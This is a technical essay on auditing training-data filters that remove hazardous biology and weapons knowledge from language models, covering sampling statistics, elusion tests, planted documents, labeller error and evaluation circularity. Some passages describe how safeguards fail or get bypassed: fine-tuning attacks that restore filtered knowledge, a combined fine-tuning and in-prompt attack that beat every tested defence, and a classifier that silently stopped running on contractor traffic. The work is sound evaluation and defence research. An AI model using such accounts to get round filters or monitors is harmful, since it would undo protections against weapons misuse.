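The last factor depends only on the collection. It is 0.55 for a test set that is 36% hazardous, like the larger of the two that O'Brien and colleagues used for their blocklist. For a corpus with one hazardous document in 1,000 it is 0.001, about 550 times smaller.

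The error rate $f$ doesn't carry over from the test either, since the blocklist flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents but only 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. It is safer to start from the share of the corpus that the filter actually removed, $s$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{s} \le \frac{b}{s}$$

The corpus had 409,935,485 documents, so the blocklist removed about 34.5 million. The table shows the precision a filter would have if it removed that many documents and caught every hazardous one.

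| Documents that meet the definition | Number in the corpus | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 million | 11.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 410,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 | 0.12% |

The first row is close to the rate Llama's labels imply for proxy knowledge, including borderline cases. A definition limited to text that gives real uplift would probably give a rate in one of the lower rows, but nobody has measured this. The calculations below assume a rate of one in 1,000.

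If a developer labels 1,000 removed documents and 12 turn out to be hazardous, the filter's estimated precision is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 2.1%. This implies that the filter caught between 210,000 and 720,000 hazardous documents. The range is wide, but a small team could label the sample in a few weeks.

### What a clean sample proves

For recall, the developer also has to know how many hazardous documents are among the 375 million that the filter kept. If a share $p$ of them is hazardous, a random sample of $n$ contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

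$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If experts label 3,000 kept documents and find nothing hazardous, the upper bound on the hazardous share is 0.1%, or about 375,000 of the kept documents. Under the assumption above, the whole corpus contains only 410,000 hazardous documents, so the sample is compatible with a recall of 8%, about what deleting 8.42% of the corpus at random would achieve.

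To show that the filter missed at most a tenth of the hazardous documents, the developer needs a sample of about 27,500 documents that contains no hazardous ones. At five minutes per document, one expert would need more than a year of full-time work to review it. Even if the filter's true recall is 98%, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains at least one hazardous document. If it contains exactly one, the upper bound on missed documents rises to about 65,000, and the developer can claim a recall of only 84%.

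After a bad result, a developer might improve the filter and draw a new sample, but it can't repeat this until a sample comes out clean. If the filter misses exactly as much as the bound allows, each sample has a 5% chance of being clean, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove a similar result for a single sample that people check repeatedly. They study legal document review, in which lawyers use software to find nearly all the documents relevant to a case. Reviewers commonly continue until the estimated recall reaches the target. In a simple case with a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the expected recall when they stop is only about 45%. A developer makes the same mistake if it lowers its threshold step by step until the estimate from the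 sample looks good enough. It should use one sample to choose the threshold and another, labelled once, to report the result.

### The elusion test and its blind spot

Lawyers have a name for the share of relevant documents among those that a search discarded, which is elusion. In a hazard filter, the equivalent is the hazardous share of the documents it kept. If $FN$ is the number of missed documents and $TN$ the number correctly left alone,

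$$\text{elusion} = \frac{FN}{FN+TN}$$

An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin may be good enough in a lawsuit where a large share of the documents matters. In the biology corpus, two percent of the kept documents is 7.5 million, eighteen times the assumed number of hazardous documents.

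Lawyers often convert elusion into recall by assuming that the people who reviewed the other documents made no mistakes. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, gives an invented example in which this assumption roughly doubles the estimated recall. Reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software set aside four million more that nobody read. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really are, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. Recall is therefore 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

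The same thing happened in practice when the law firm Redgrave compared two ways of searching 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. ACEDS reports that the older method's recall was 100% according to an elusion test and 64% according to an expert who checked a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions. The elusion test was right about the documents the software had discarded, but the missing relevant documents were among those that human reviewers had read and rejected. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection.

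The lawyers' shortcut would be far more misleading for a hazard filter. If the developer counted all 34.5 million removed documents as hazardous and added the 375,000 possible misses from the clean sample of 3,000, it would calculate a recall of 99%. Given the same sample, the true recall could be as low as 8%.

In a two-stage filter, the equivalent of the reviewers' rejected pile is the set of documents that the blocklist flags and the classifier then clears. The version of the biology filter with a threshold of 0.5 cleared about 31 million pretraining documents this way. An auditor who sampled only documents the blocklist never flagged would miss every mistake the classifier made. Two American courts have rejected elusion-only tests and ordered separate samples from each group of documents. A developer should likewise take separate samples of the documents its filter removed, those the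 classifier cleared and those the blocklist never flagged.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Separate samples don't have to be in proportion to the size of each group. A document that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be hazardous than a recipe, so the auditor can sample more heavily near the threshold and correct for it afterwards. If group $h$ has $N_h$ documents and the auditor finds $x_h$ hazardous ones in a sample of $n_h$, the estimated number of misses is

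$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h$$

Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) describe a research competition in legal search that evaluated entrants using this kind of sample, in which documents had unequal but known chances of selection.

Suppose 15 million of the kept documents scored near the threshold and 30,000 of them are hazardous, while the other 360 million include 6,000 hazardous documents. A simple random sample of 20,000 would contain about two hazardous documents. If the auditor instead takes 10,000 from each group, the sample near the threshold should contain about 20, each representing 1,500 documents. That gives an estimate of 30,000 hazardous documents near the threshold, with an interval of roughly 18,000 to 46,000, which is far more precise than an estimate based on two documents.

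However, the sample from the other group will probably contain no misses, in which case the rule of three allows for up to 108,000 misses in that group. A single miss in the sample would add 36,000 to the estimate. Heavy sampling near the threshold gives a good estimate of the misses that scored just below it, but does little to bound the number of hazardous documents that scored far below it, such as a plain-language forum post or a page in Korean. The auditor can reduce this problem by grouping documents with a different tool, such as a language model that applies the rubric, since it may miss different documents.

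The estimate is valid with any grouping, even a poor one, as long as every kept document had a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* didn't meet this condition, because it sampled only from the 4.7% of documents with the highest harm scores.

### Planting known documents

To avoid searching for rare hazardous documents, the developer can add some that experts have already identified to the corpus before filtering, then count how many the filter removes. If it removes all of 300 planted documents, the rule of three gives a recall of at least 99% at 95% confidence. This takes about a hundredth of the labels that the clean sample needed, and the number doesn't depend on the base rate of hazardous documents.

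That recall applies only to documents like the planted ones. If all 300 are scientific papers, the result doesn't measure recall on forum posts. The blocklist's 98% recall in prepared tests has the same limitation. The planted documents should therefore come from people who didn't help build the filter and who searched for hazardous text in their own way. The documents should also cover several genres and languages, with enough of each to report its recall separately.

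Planting documents in the corpus tests the earlier processing steps as well as the classifier. A document may pass through software that extracts its text, identifies its language, removes duplicates and rates its quality, and any of these steps can change what the hazard filter receives. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on French and English language models, describes inserting questions from standard AI tests into a large corpus and checking how quality classifiers ranked them. One classifier, built for the DCLM web collection, put every question from two of the tests in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would make those questions about twenty times as common in the training data.

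O'Brien and colleagues trained on a version of DCLM, so quality filtering may already have changed how common exam-like text was in their corpus. Planted documents can reveal effects like this, but the auditor has to record which stage removed each one. If the quality filter drops a planted forum post, the hazard filter never processes it, and counting the post as caught would inflate the hazard filter's measured recall.

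The developer also has to remove the documents it planted to test the filter. The corpus in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes 60,000 documents that the team planted for experiments on poisoned data and false beliefs. The team never ran the experiments, but the documents are still in the released data. If a developer left hazardous test documents in its corpus this way, it would be adding the material it was trying to remove. It should tag all planted documents so that it can find and remove them, or run the whole test on a copy of part of the corpus that it never uses for training.

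### When the labellers make mistakes

All these calculations treat the labels as correct. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites an earlier estimate that people judging relevance agree with one another at only about 65% recall and 65% precision. Hazard labellers with detailed rules may do better. But if they recognise only 65% of hazardous documents, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 578,000 misses, more than the assumed total, and the clean sample of 27,500 has to grow to about 42,000.

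The standard correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let $\theta$ be the true hazardous share, $q_1$ the share of hazardous documents that labellers mark as hazardous, and $q_0$ the share of harmless documents that they mark as harmless. The share they mark as hazardous is then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

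and solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose labellers mark 30 of 27,500 kept documents as hazardous, and that they recognise 80% of hazardous documents and wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless ones. About 27 of the 30 are then probably false alarms, and the formula gives about 43,000 missed documents in the corpus. If the false alarm rate is actually 0.05%, the estimate is 277,000. If it is 0.12%, the estimate is negative. The auditor would need around 15,000 documents known to be harmless to measure that rate within 0.05 percentage points.

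Other researchers have run into the same limits. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, the labelling model had a false alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model marked a smaller share than that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover defects from a labeller that never flags anything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when labellers barely distinguish the two kinds of document, the formula's denominator is close to zero, which makes the result unstable.

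The correction also assumes that labellers make mistakes at the same rate on all kinds of text. The study of AI reviews measured its model's error rates on pairs of comments that involved AI reviewers, then applied those rates to pairs written by people, an assumption it describes as plausible but untested. An auditor who measures labellers' error rates on English papers and applies them to Korean forum posts is making a stronger assumption.

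*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the labellers, and a method for dividing the checking effort between the two kinds of error. For rare hazards, most of that effort should go to false alarms. The simplest way to check for them is to have two more experts read the 30 documents marked as hazardous. This won't find hazardous documents that the first labellers missed, so the auditor should also slip some known hazardous documents into the labellers' pile and count how many they recognise.

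Labellers shouldn't know which documents the filter removed. ACEDS warns that people who know they are checking discarded documents may expect to find nothing relevant. An auditor can avoid this by mixing removed, kept and planted documents. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) add in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that the labels must be independent of the process under test. An audit of the biology classifier should therefore not rely on labels from Llama, which helped train it.

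### What an audit report should contain

An audit is hard to interpret without details of how the auditor ran it. The guild of magicians could report the following for its filter on the million-document corpus from the first example of counting errors. The findings are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rules | Version 3, with the list of ten permitted books and the exception for accident reports |
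| Filter | Version and threshold, fixed before sampling |
| Sampling frame | The whole corpus: 1,000 of 10,890 removed documents and 5,000 of 989,110 kept ones, at random |
| Labellers | Two illusion builders who didn't know the filter's decisions, and a third for disagreements |
| Agreement | κ of 0.71 before discussion; labellers recognised 45 of 50 known hazardous documents |
| Precision | 83 of 1,000 hazardous: 8.3% (95% interval 6.7% to 10.2%) |
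| Missed documents | 1 of 5,000 hazardous: about 200 (5 to 1,100) |
| Recall | 82% (about 45% to 99%) |

The recall interval includes only the uncertainty about missed documents, so the full interval is slightly wider. If 82% were reported without an interval, a reader could easily mistake it for a precise measurement.

The rules need a version number because labels from different versions don't measure the same thing. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the guidelines were still changing while reviewers rated the commentary a model had written for the corpus, so the team calls its agreement figures illustrative. The same prompt also gave κ values that differed by about 0.13 between runs, so an auditor who uses a model as a labeller should report several runs.

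For protein data, a precise rule can make sampling unnecessary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the versions of the taxonomy and virus-host databases it used, so others can rebuild the removed set and check every sequence.

For text, the sampling frame determines what the results cover. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four filters for offensive content. Its sampling frame contains 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged and 257,210 that none did, all from documents with at least one flagged sentence. This suits the paper's purpose, which includes comparing how often filters flag text about different identity groups. A developer who used the same frame to estimate misses would learn nothing about documents in which no filter had flagged a sentence.

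An audit should also report results by source and language, which a sample drawn in proportion to the corpus can't provide. If the sample contains no misses, the rule of three gives each group the same upper bound on missed documents as the whole corpus, because a smaller group also has fewer labels. With 27,500 labels, the bound is 41,000 missed documents in the entire kept corpus, and all of them could be in one language. Small sources hardly appear in the sample. A proportional sample of 27,500 from the annealing data in *Deep Ignorance* would include about 765 StackExchange documents and only six of the Camel biology questions. The auditor should set a minimum number of labels for each group that matters, and list the groups with too few labels to support any estimate.

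## Evidence that a deployed filter follows its definition

An audit can show how well a filter sorts the documents it receives. A developer that says it has filtered dangerous knowledge out of a model is also claiming that the filter ran on all the training data, that it removed what the hazard definition covers, and that the finished model lacks the knowledge.

A developer can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The guild of magicians could run an excellent filter on its web pages but forget to filter a folder of scanned magazines. It could run a poor filter on all its data but train a model too small to retain what got through. It could also delete every page its rules cover and still end up with a model that can infer how the cabinet illusion works from the patent the guild decided to keep.

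| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The filter ran on all the data | Counts of documents received, removed and kept for each source | A source bypasses the filter and no log records it |
| The filter removed what the definition covers | Expert labels on samples of removed and kept documents | The labelling rules have drifted from the definition |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Test questions, fine-tuning attacks, an unfiltered model for comparison | The questions leave out the same topics as the filter |

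Most of the public evidence concerns the model's knowledge.

### How far the scores fell

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist lowered average accuracy on the proxy questions from 39.66% to 29.90%, and the filter that Chen and colleagues chose lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25% in both cases, so Chen and colleagues report how much of the accuracy above guessing survives the filter:

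$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - 25}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25}$$

Their filter's score is 0.67, which means it removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Given the published margins of 0.4 points on each accuracy, the reduction could be from about 28% to 39%. The same formula gives 0.33 for the blocklist, a reduction of two thirds.

The models' different starting points explain much of why the blocklist looks twice as effective. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. By this estimate, filtering reduced $k$ from about 20% to 7% in *Deep Ignorance* and from about 12% to 8% in the Anthropic study. The comparison is rough because the teams used different selections of questions. Still, neither filter had much knowledge to remove. Leading models have far more, and neither study measured how much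 of it a filter would remove.

Both teams made sure that the filtered models didn't score lower just because they had less training. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both versions had the same number of examples. Without an unfiltered model that had the same amount of training to compare against, a low score may only mean that the filtered model is weak.

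A model test can also detect filter failures that a test on labelled documents would miss, because the model trained on the real corpus, including forum posts and other kinds of page that nobody thought to put in a test set. If many of those pages had passed the filter and contained the answers, the model's score would probably have stayed high. A large drop is therefore some evidence of good recall across genres, at least for the facts tested and for a model of that size. A larger model might learn the same facts from the few documents that remain.

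### A gap that every test shares

These tests are weak because they share a source with the filter. *Deep Ignorance* took its blocklist, most of its hazardous seeds and its final questions from WMDP, whose biology questions cover six topics, including dual-use virology, reverse genetics and research on viral vectors. If a hazard definition includes a topic outside these six, the seeds lack it, the filter probably misses it and the questions don't cover it.

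Suppose the guild's definition covers ten kinds of illusion, but the guild takes both its seeds and its test questions from an encyclopedia that describes six. The filter removes 95% of the text about those six and none of the text about the other four. If the corpus has equal amounts of text on all ten, recall is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

The trained model will score close to guessing, just as it would if recall were 95%. Writing another thousand questions from the encyclopedia wouldn't reveal the problem.

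The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is less circular because its classifier was trained on examples written to fit a constitution. But they compared their detectors on documents that answered WMDP questions, then used WMDP again to choose between filters and thresholds. This favours the tool that works best on WMDP's topics, even if another would follow the constitution more closely. WMDP is also a common test for other safeguards, so developers who compare results may all miss the same hazards.

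Glarou and Jaggi point out a similar problem in their own experiments on medicine. They used the same classifier to filter the training data and to sort the held-out web pages into medical and general test sets. If it wrongly labeled dental pages as general, those pages would stay in the training data, and the model's knowledge of dentistry would count as general ability that the filter had preserved.

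Their results also show that such a split can make a filter look better than it is. The filtered models did slightly better than unfiltered ones on the general pages, as one would expect, since the classifier had cleared all of those pages and everything the filtered models trained on. But they did worse on biology questions from MMLU, an outside test. The team also tested the models on PubMed papers, several medical exams and other collections that the classifier hadn't sorted, and describes this coverage as helpful but not exhaustive.

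A developer can reduce the problem by asking specialists to write questions directly from the hazard definition, without seeing the seeds, the blocklist or WMDP. The *BioTIER* prompts could be part of this test. If a filtered model scores near chance on WMDP but does well on the new questions, the developer has found a gap in the filter that the usual tests could not detect.

### Clean data and an unsafe model

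Even when a filter has removed nearly everything it should, the model may still be able to do what the developer wanted to prevent. To study this, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same kind of image generator on datasets in which a safety classifier had labelled between 0% and 9.6% of the images unsafe, for example for showing violence or nudity. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

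| Training images | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 9.6% labelled unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% labelled unsafe (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| None labelled unsafe | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four safety classifiers | 13.6% |

Filtering reduced the unsafe output, but most of it remained. The team tried the strictest version, shown in the last row, because mislabelled training images could have been the cause. It discarded 14.7% of the pool and lowered the rate by only three more points. A majority vote of classifiers not used in the selection labelled only 1.0% of the admitted images unsafe, which seems far too few to explain the result. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model combines harmless elements into unsafe pictures.

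Some of the remainder came from the generator's text encoder, which other people had trained on data that the filter never screened. Replacing it with a safety-trained encoder lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. A language model developer faces a similar coverage problem if part of its corpus was written by an older, unfiltered model.

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images the models generated were unsafe, regardless of how many unsafe images were in the training data. A developer that tested only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that filtering made no difference and that all the models were fairly safe.

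These results probably exaggerate the problem for technical hazards. A model trained on pictures of people and of blood can combine them, while a working laboratory method depends on particular facts that are harder to guess. But models do infer some things from permitted material in technical subjects, as the protein models did.

### Missing or merely hidden

Test questions also can't distinguish a model that never learned something from one that learned it but doesn't reveal it. Fine-tuning is a better test, because a little training on related text usually brings hidden knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this training, outperforming existing safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. This is the strongest public evidence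 that a filter kept knowledge out of a language model, though it concerns proxy knowledge.

The medical experiments look much less encouraging. After filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The measure probably explains part of the contrast. A model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts an exam would test. A developer that reports resistance to fine-tuning should therefore say what the attacker was trying to restore.

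A model that lacks the knowledge can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the relevant text in the prompt.

### What developers disclose

*Deep Ignorance* gives outsiders the most material for checking a filter. O'Brien and colleagues released their training data, code and models, and report how many documents each filter removed. Anyone can run a different filter on the same data and see which documents the two classify differently. The main omission is the list of risk categories.

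Chen and colleagues published less detail. They report F1 scores on synthetic documents and the effect on trained models, but not how much text the filter removed. For the constitution that defined harm, they refer readers to an example in the paper by Sharma and colleagues. They describe an experiment and don't name a released Claude model that used the filter.

Companies' documents about released models are shorter still. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the hazard filter in one sentence about reusing the filters from GPT-4o, and gives no labelling rules, volumes or error rates. Even if OpenAI had published error rates for GPT-4o's data, they might not apply to gpt-oss, whose training data concentrates on science, mathematics and code. Such a corpus probably contains more technical biology, and so more documents that are hard to classify.

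The one figure is the halving of several biology datasets, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* doesn't explain how the company chose what to cut. If the choice was random, a fact that appeared in five documents would have a 97% chance of surviving in at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

Halving a dataset at random makes facts rarer but removes few of them entirely. If OpenAI instead removed the most worrying half, the effect could be much larger, but a reader can't tell which it did.

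For GPT-5, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", which could describe almost any filter. The company decided to treat the reasoning version of the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI therefore didn't consider the filtering enough to rule out that ability.

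OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model the way an attacker might, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version didn't reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry. This is useful evidence about the model, but the model might have fallen short of that level without the filter. The result is evidence about the filter only if somebody applies the same attack to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

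Developers have some reason to be brief, because a detailed list of what a filter removes would also be a guide to what is dangerous. But the share of documents removed from each source, the size of the labelled sample and the estimated precision would be of little use to an attacker.

### A nuclear classifier built from restricted criteria

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Their work shows how a developer can test a tool without publishing its criteria. The classifier checks conversations with Claude and doesn't filter training data, but the same validation method could be used for a data filter.

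The agency's staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of risk indicators, classified at a level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The two sides repeated this cycle to improve precision. The process didn't require the agency to reveal classified information or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

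The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right on 96.2% overall. These figures imply the mix of the test. If $h$ is the share of concerning prompts, then

$$1 - 0.052\,h = 0.962 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 0.73$$

So only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the true false alarm rate could be almost 4%. A rate that high would matter in real traffic, where harmless conversations about nuclear subjects presumably far outnumber dangerous ones.

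The classifier produced false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. A training filter that processes one document at a time has no equivalent tool, and could delete news articles by making the same mistake.

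The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The team did not know the classifier was running and so was not trying to test it, which makes this better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect.

The most valuable feature of the arrangement is that people at the agency who know the hazard itself checked the tool's decisions, which gave them a chance to notice anything the indicators had left out. In most filter projects, the checkers are people who know the rules and check whether the tool follows them. The agency's chance of finding omissions was limited, because the test prompts were derived from its own examples and could have the same omissions.

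An agency could apply the method to a training filter by labeling a sample of removed and kept documents. Marking a public web page as hazardous may confirm that the page is accurate, and that confirmation could itself be secret, so the agency could return only the number of hazardous documents in each group. The developer would then learn the filter's precision and recall, but not which documents it had misjudged.

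Anthropic describes a similar revision cycle for the biology classifiers on its model Fable 5. It rewrote the rules to permit more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. A developer could record the same steps for a training filter, so that an outsider could trace each change in the definition to a change in the filter.

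### A classifier that wasn't running

All this evidence about accuracy applies only if the tool is switched on. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a case in which it wasn't. That case also concerns conversations rather than training data, but a training filter could easily fail in the same way.

According to Constantin, the company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received a record of the conversations that the classifiers would have caught.

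Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. This is partly reassuring, but the review could only find what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful.

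Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the gap, because they could have scored perfectly on every benchmark throughout those eleven months. The missing logs made the gap harder to notice, since a stream with no recorded flags looks the same as a stream with no dangerous conversations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees with the company that the main worry is what the incident implies about other mistakes of the same kind.

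A training corpus leaves room for many such mistakes. A developer might exempt a licensed collection of journals because it comes from a trusted publisher, or add a late batch of data after the filter has run. A program might crash halfway through a file and pass on the rest unchecked. Companies also train models on conversations with contractors, so hazardous text could enter at a stage that the pretraining filter doesn't cover.

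Simple bookkeeping would catch most of these. For each source, the number of documents received should equal the number removed plus the number kept, and every document should have a recorded score and filter version. A source from which the filter removed nothing deserves a closer look. If similar sources lose 1% of their documents, one with 1,000 documents would lose none by chance only about once in 23,000 times, assuming the documents are independent:

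$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

The risk report also contains a useful model for disclosing coverage. It lists how much of each kind of traffic is checked by a different safeguard, the monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI systems inside the company. According to the same commentary, coverage ranges from 100% for some output from common coding and agent tools to 0.02%, checked inconsistently, for miscellaneous traffic. A similar table for a training filter would list each data source at each stage of training and the share of it that the filter processed.

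### What an outside assessor would need

Outsiders have reviewed AI developers' safety work, though the best-documented reviews deal with subjects other than data filters. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning attacks on gpt-oss. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's seventeen recommendations, and METR believes it at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. One of those six concerned a test on laboratory protocols that had overestimated performance in an earlier version. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. Such a review can improve the evidence about what a model knows, but it doesn't establish which documents a filter removed.

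Anthropic gave METR five passages withheld from the public, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions so that METR could review its claims about automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. An assessor of a filter would need similar documents, including the hazard definition, every version of the labelling rules, and the threshold. The assessor would also need to examine the data.

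Coverage is the easiest of the three claims to check because it takes computation but no experts. The assessor draws random documents from the data the developer trained on and runs the filter on them again. None should score above the threshold. If a million documents produce no hits, the rule of three implies that at most about three in a million should have been removed and weren't. In a corpus of 400 million, that is up to about 1,200 documents, and they could all be in one small source, so the assessor should also sample each source separately. Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations was a test of this kind, done after the fact with a different model.

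The assessor needs access to both the removed and the kept documents to check whether the filter follows the definition. If the developer permanently deletes the removed documents, this check is impossible. Because the texts may be confidential or under copyright, the assessor might work on the developer's computers and take away only counts.

To test the knowledge claim, an assessor needs access to the model, with permission to fine-tune it and to ask it questions that the developer hasn't seen. The assessor also needs an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Training a second leading model for this purpose would cost far too much, but a developer could train two smaller models on samples of the same data, one with the filter and one without. The assessor would then have to judge how far the result extends to the full-sized model.

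The specific gaps found in a filter should not be published, especially for open-weight models, because an attacker could use a list of missed topics to infer what hazardous knowledge the model is likely to contain. Anthropic similarly left specific weaknesses of its internal monitors out of its published risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. An assessor could publish overall error rates and give the developer the details.

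The formal requirements that developers describe are much more general. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic names its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its compliance document for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and for other regulations. Anthropic says there that the framework explains how it assesses and mitigates CBRN and other threats, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. A company could meet that description without reporting an error rate for a training filter or saying whether it uses one.

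The company also has some discretion over outside review of the risk reports. According to the hub, the reports are subject to review by independent external parties. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance, can request such a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report, which disclosed the missing classifiers.
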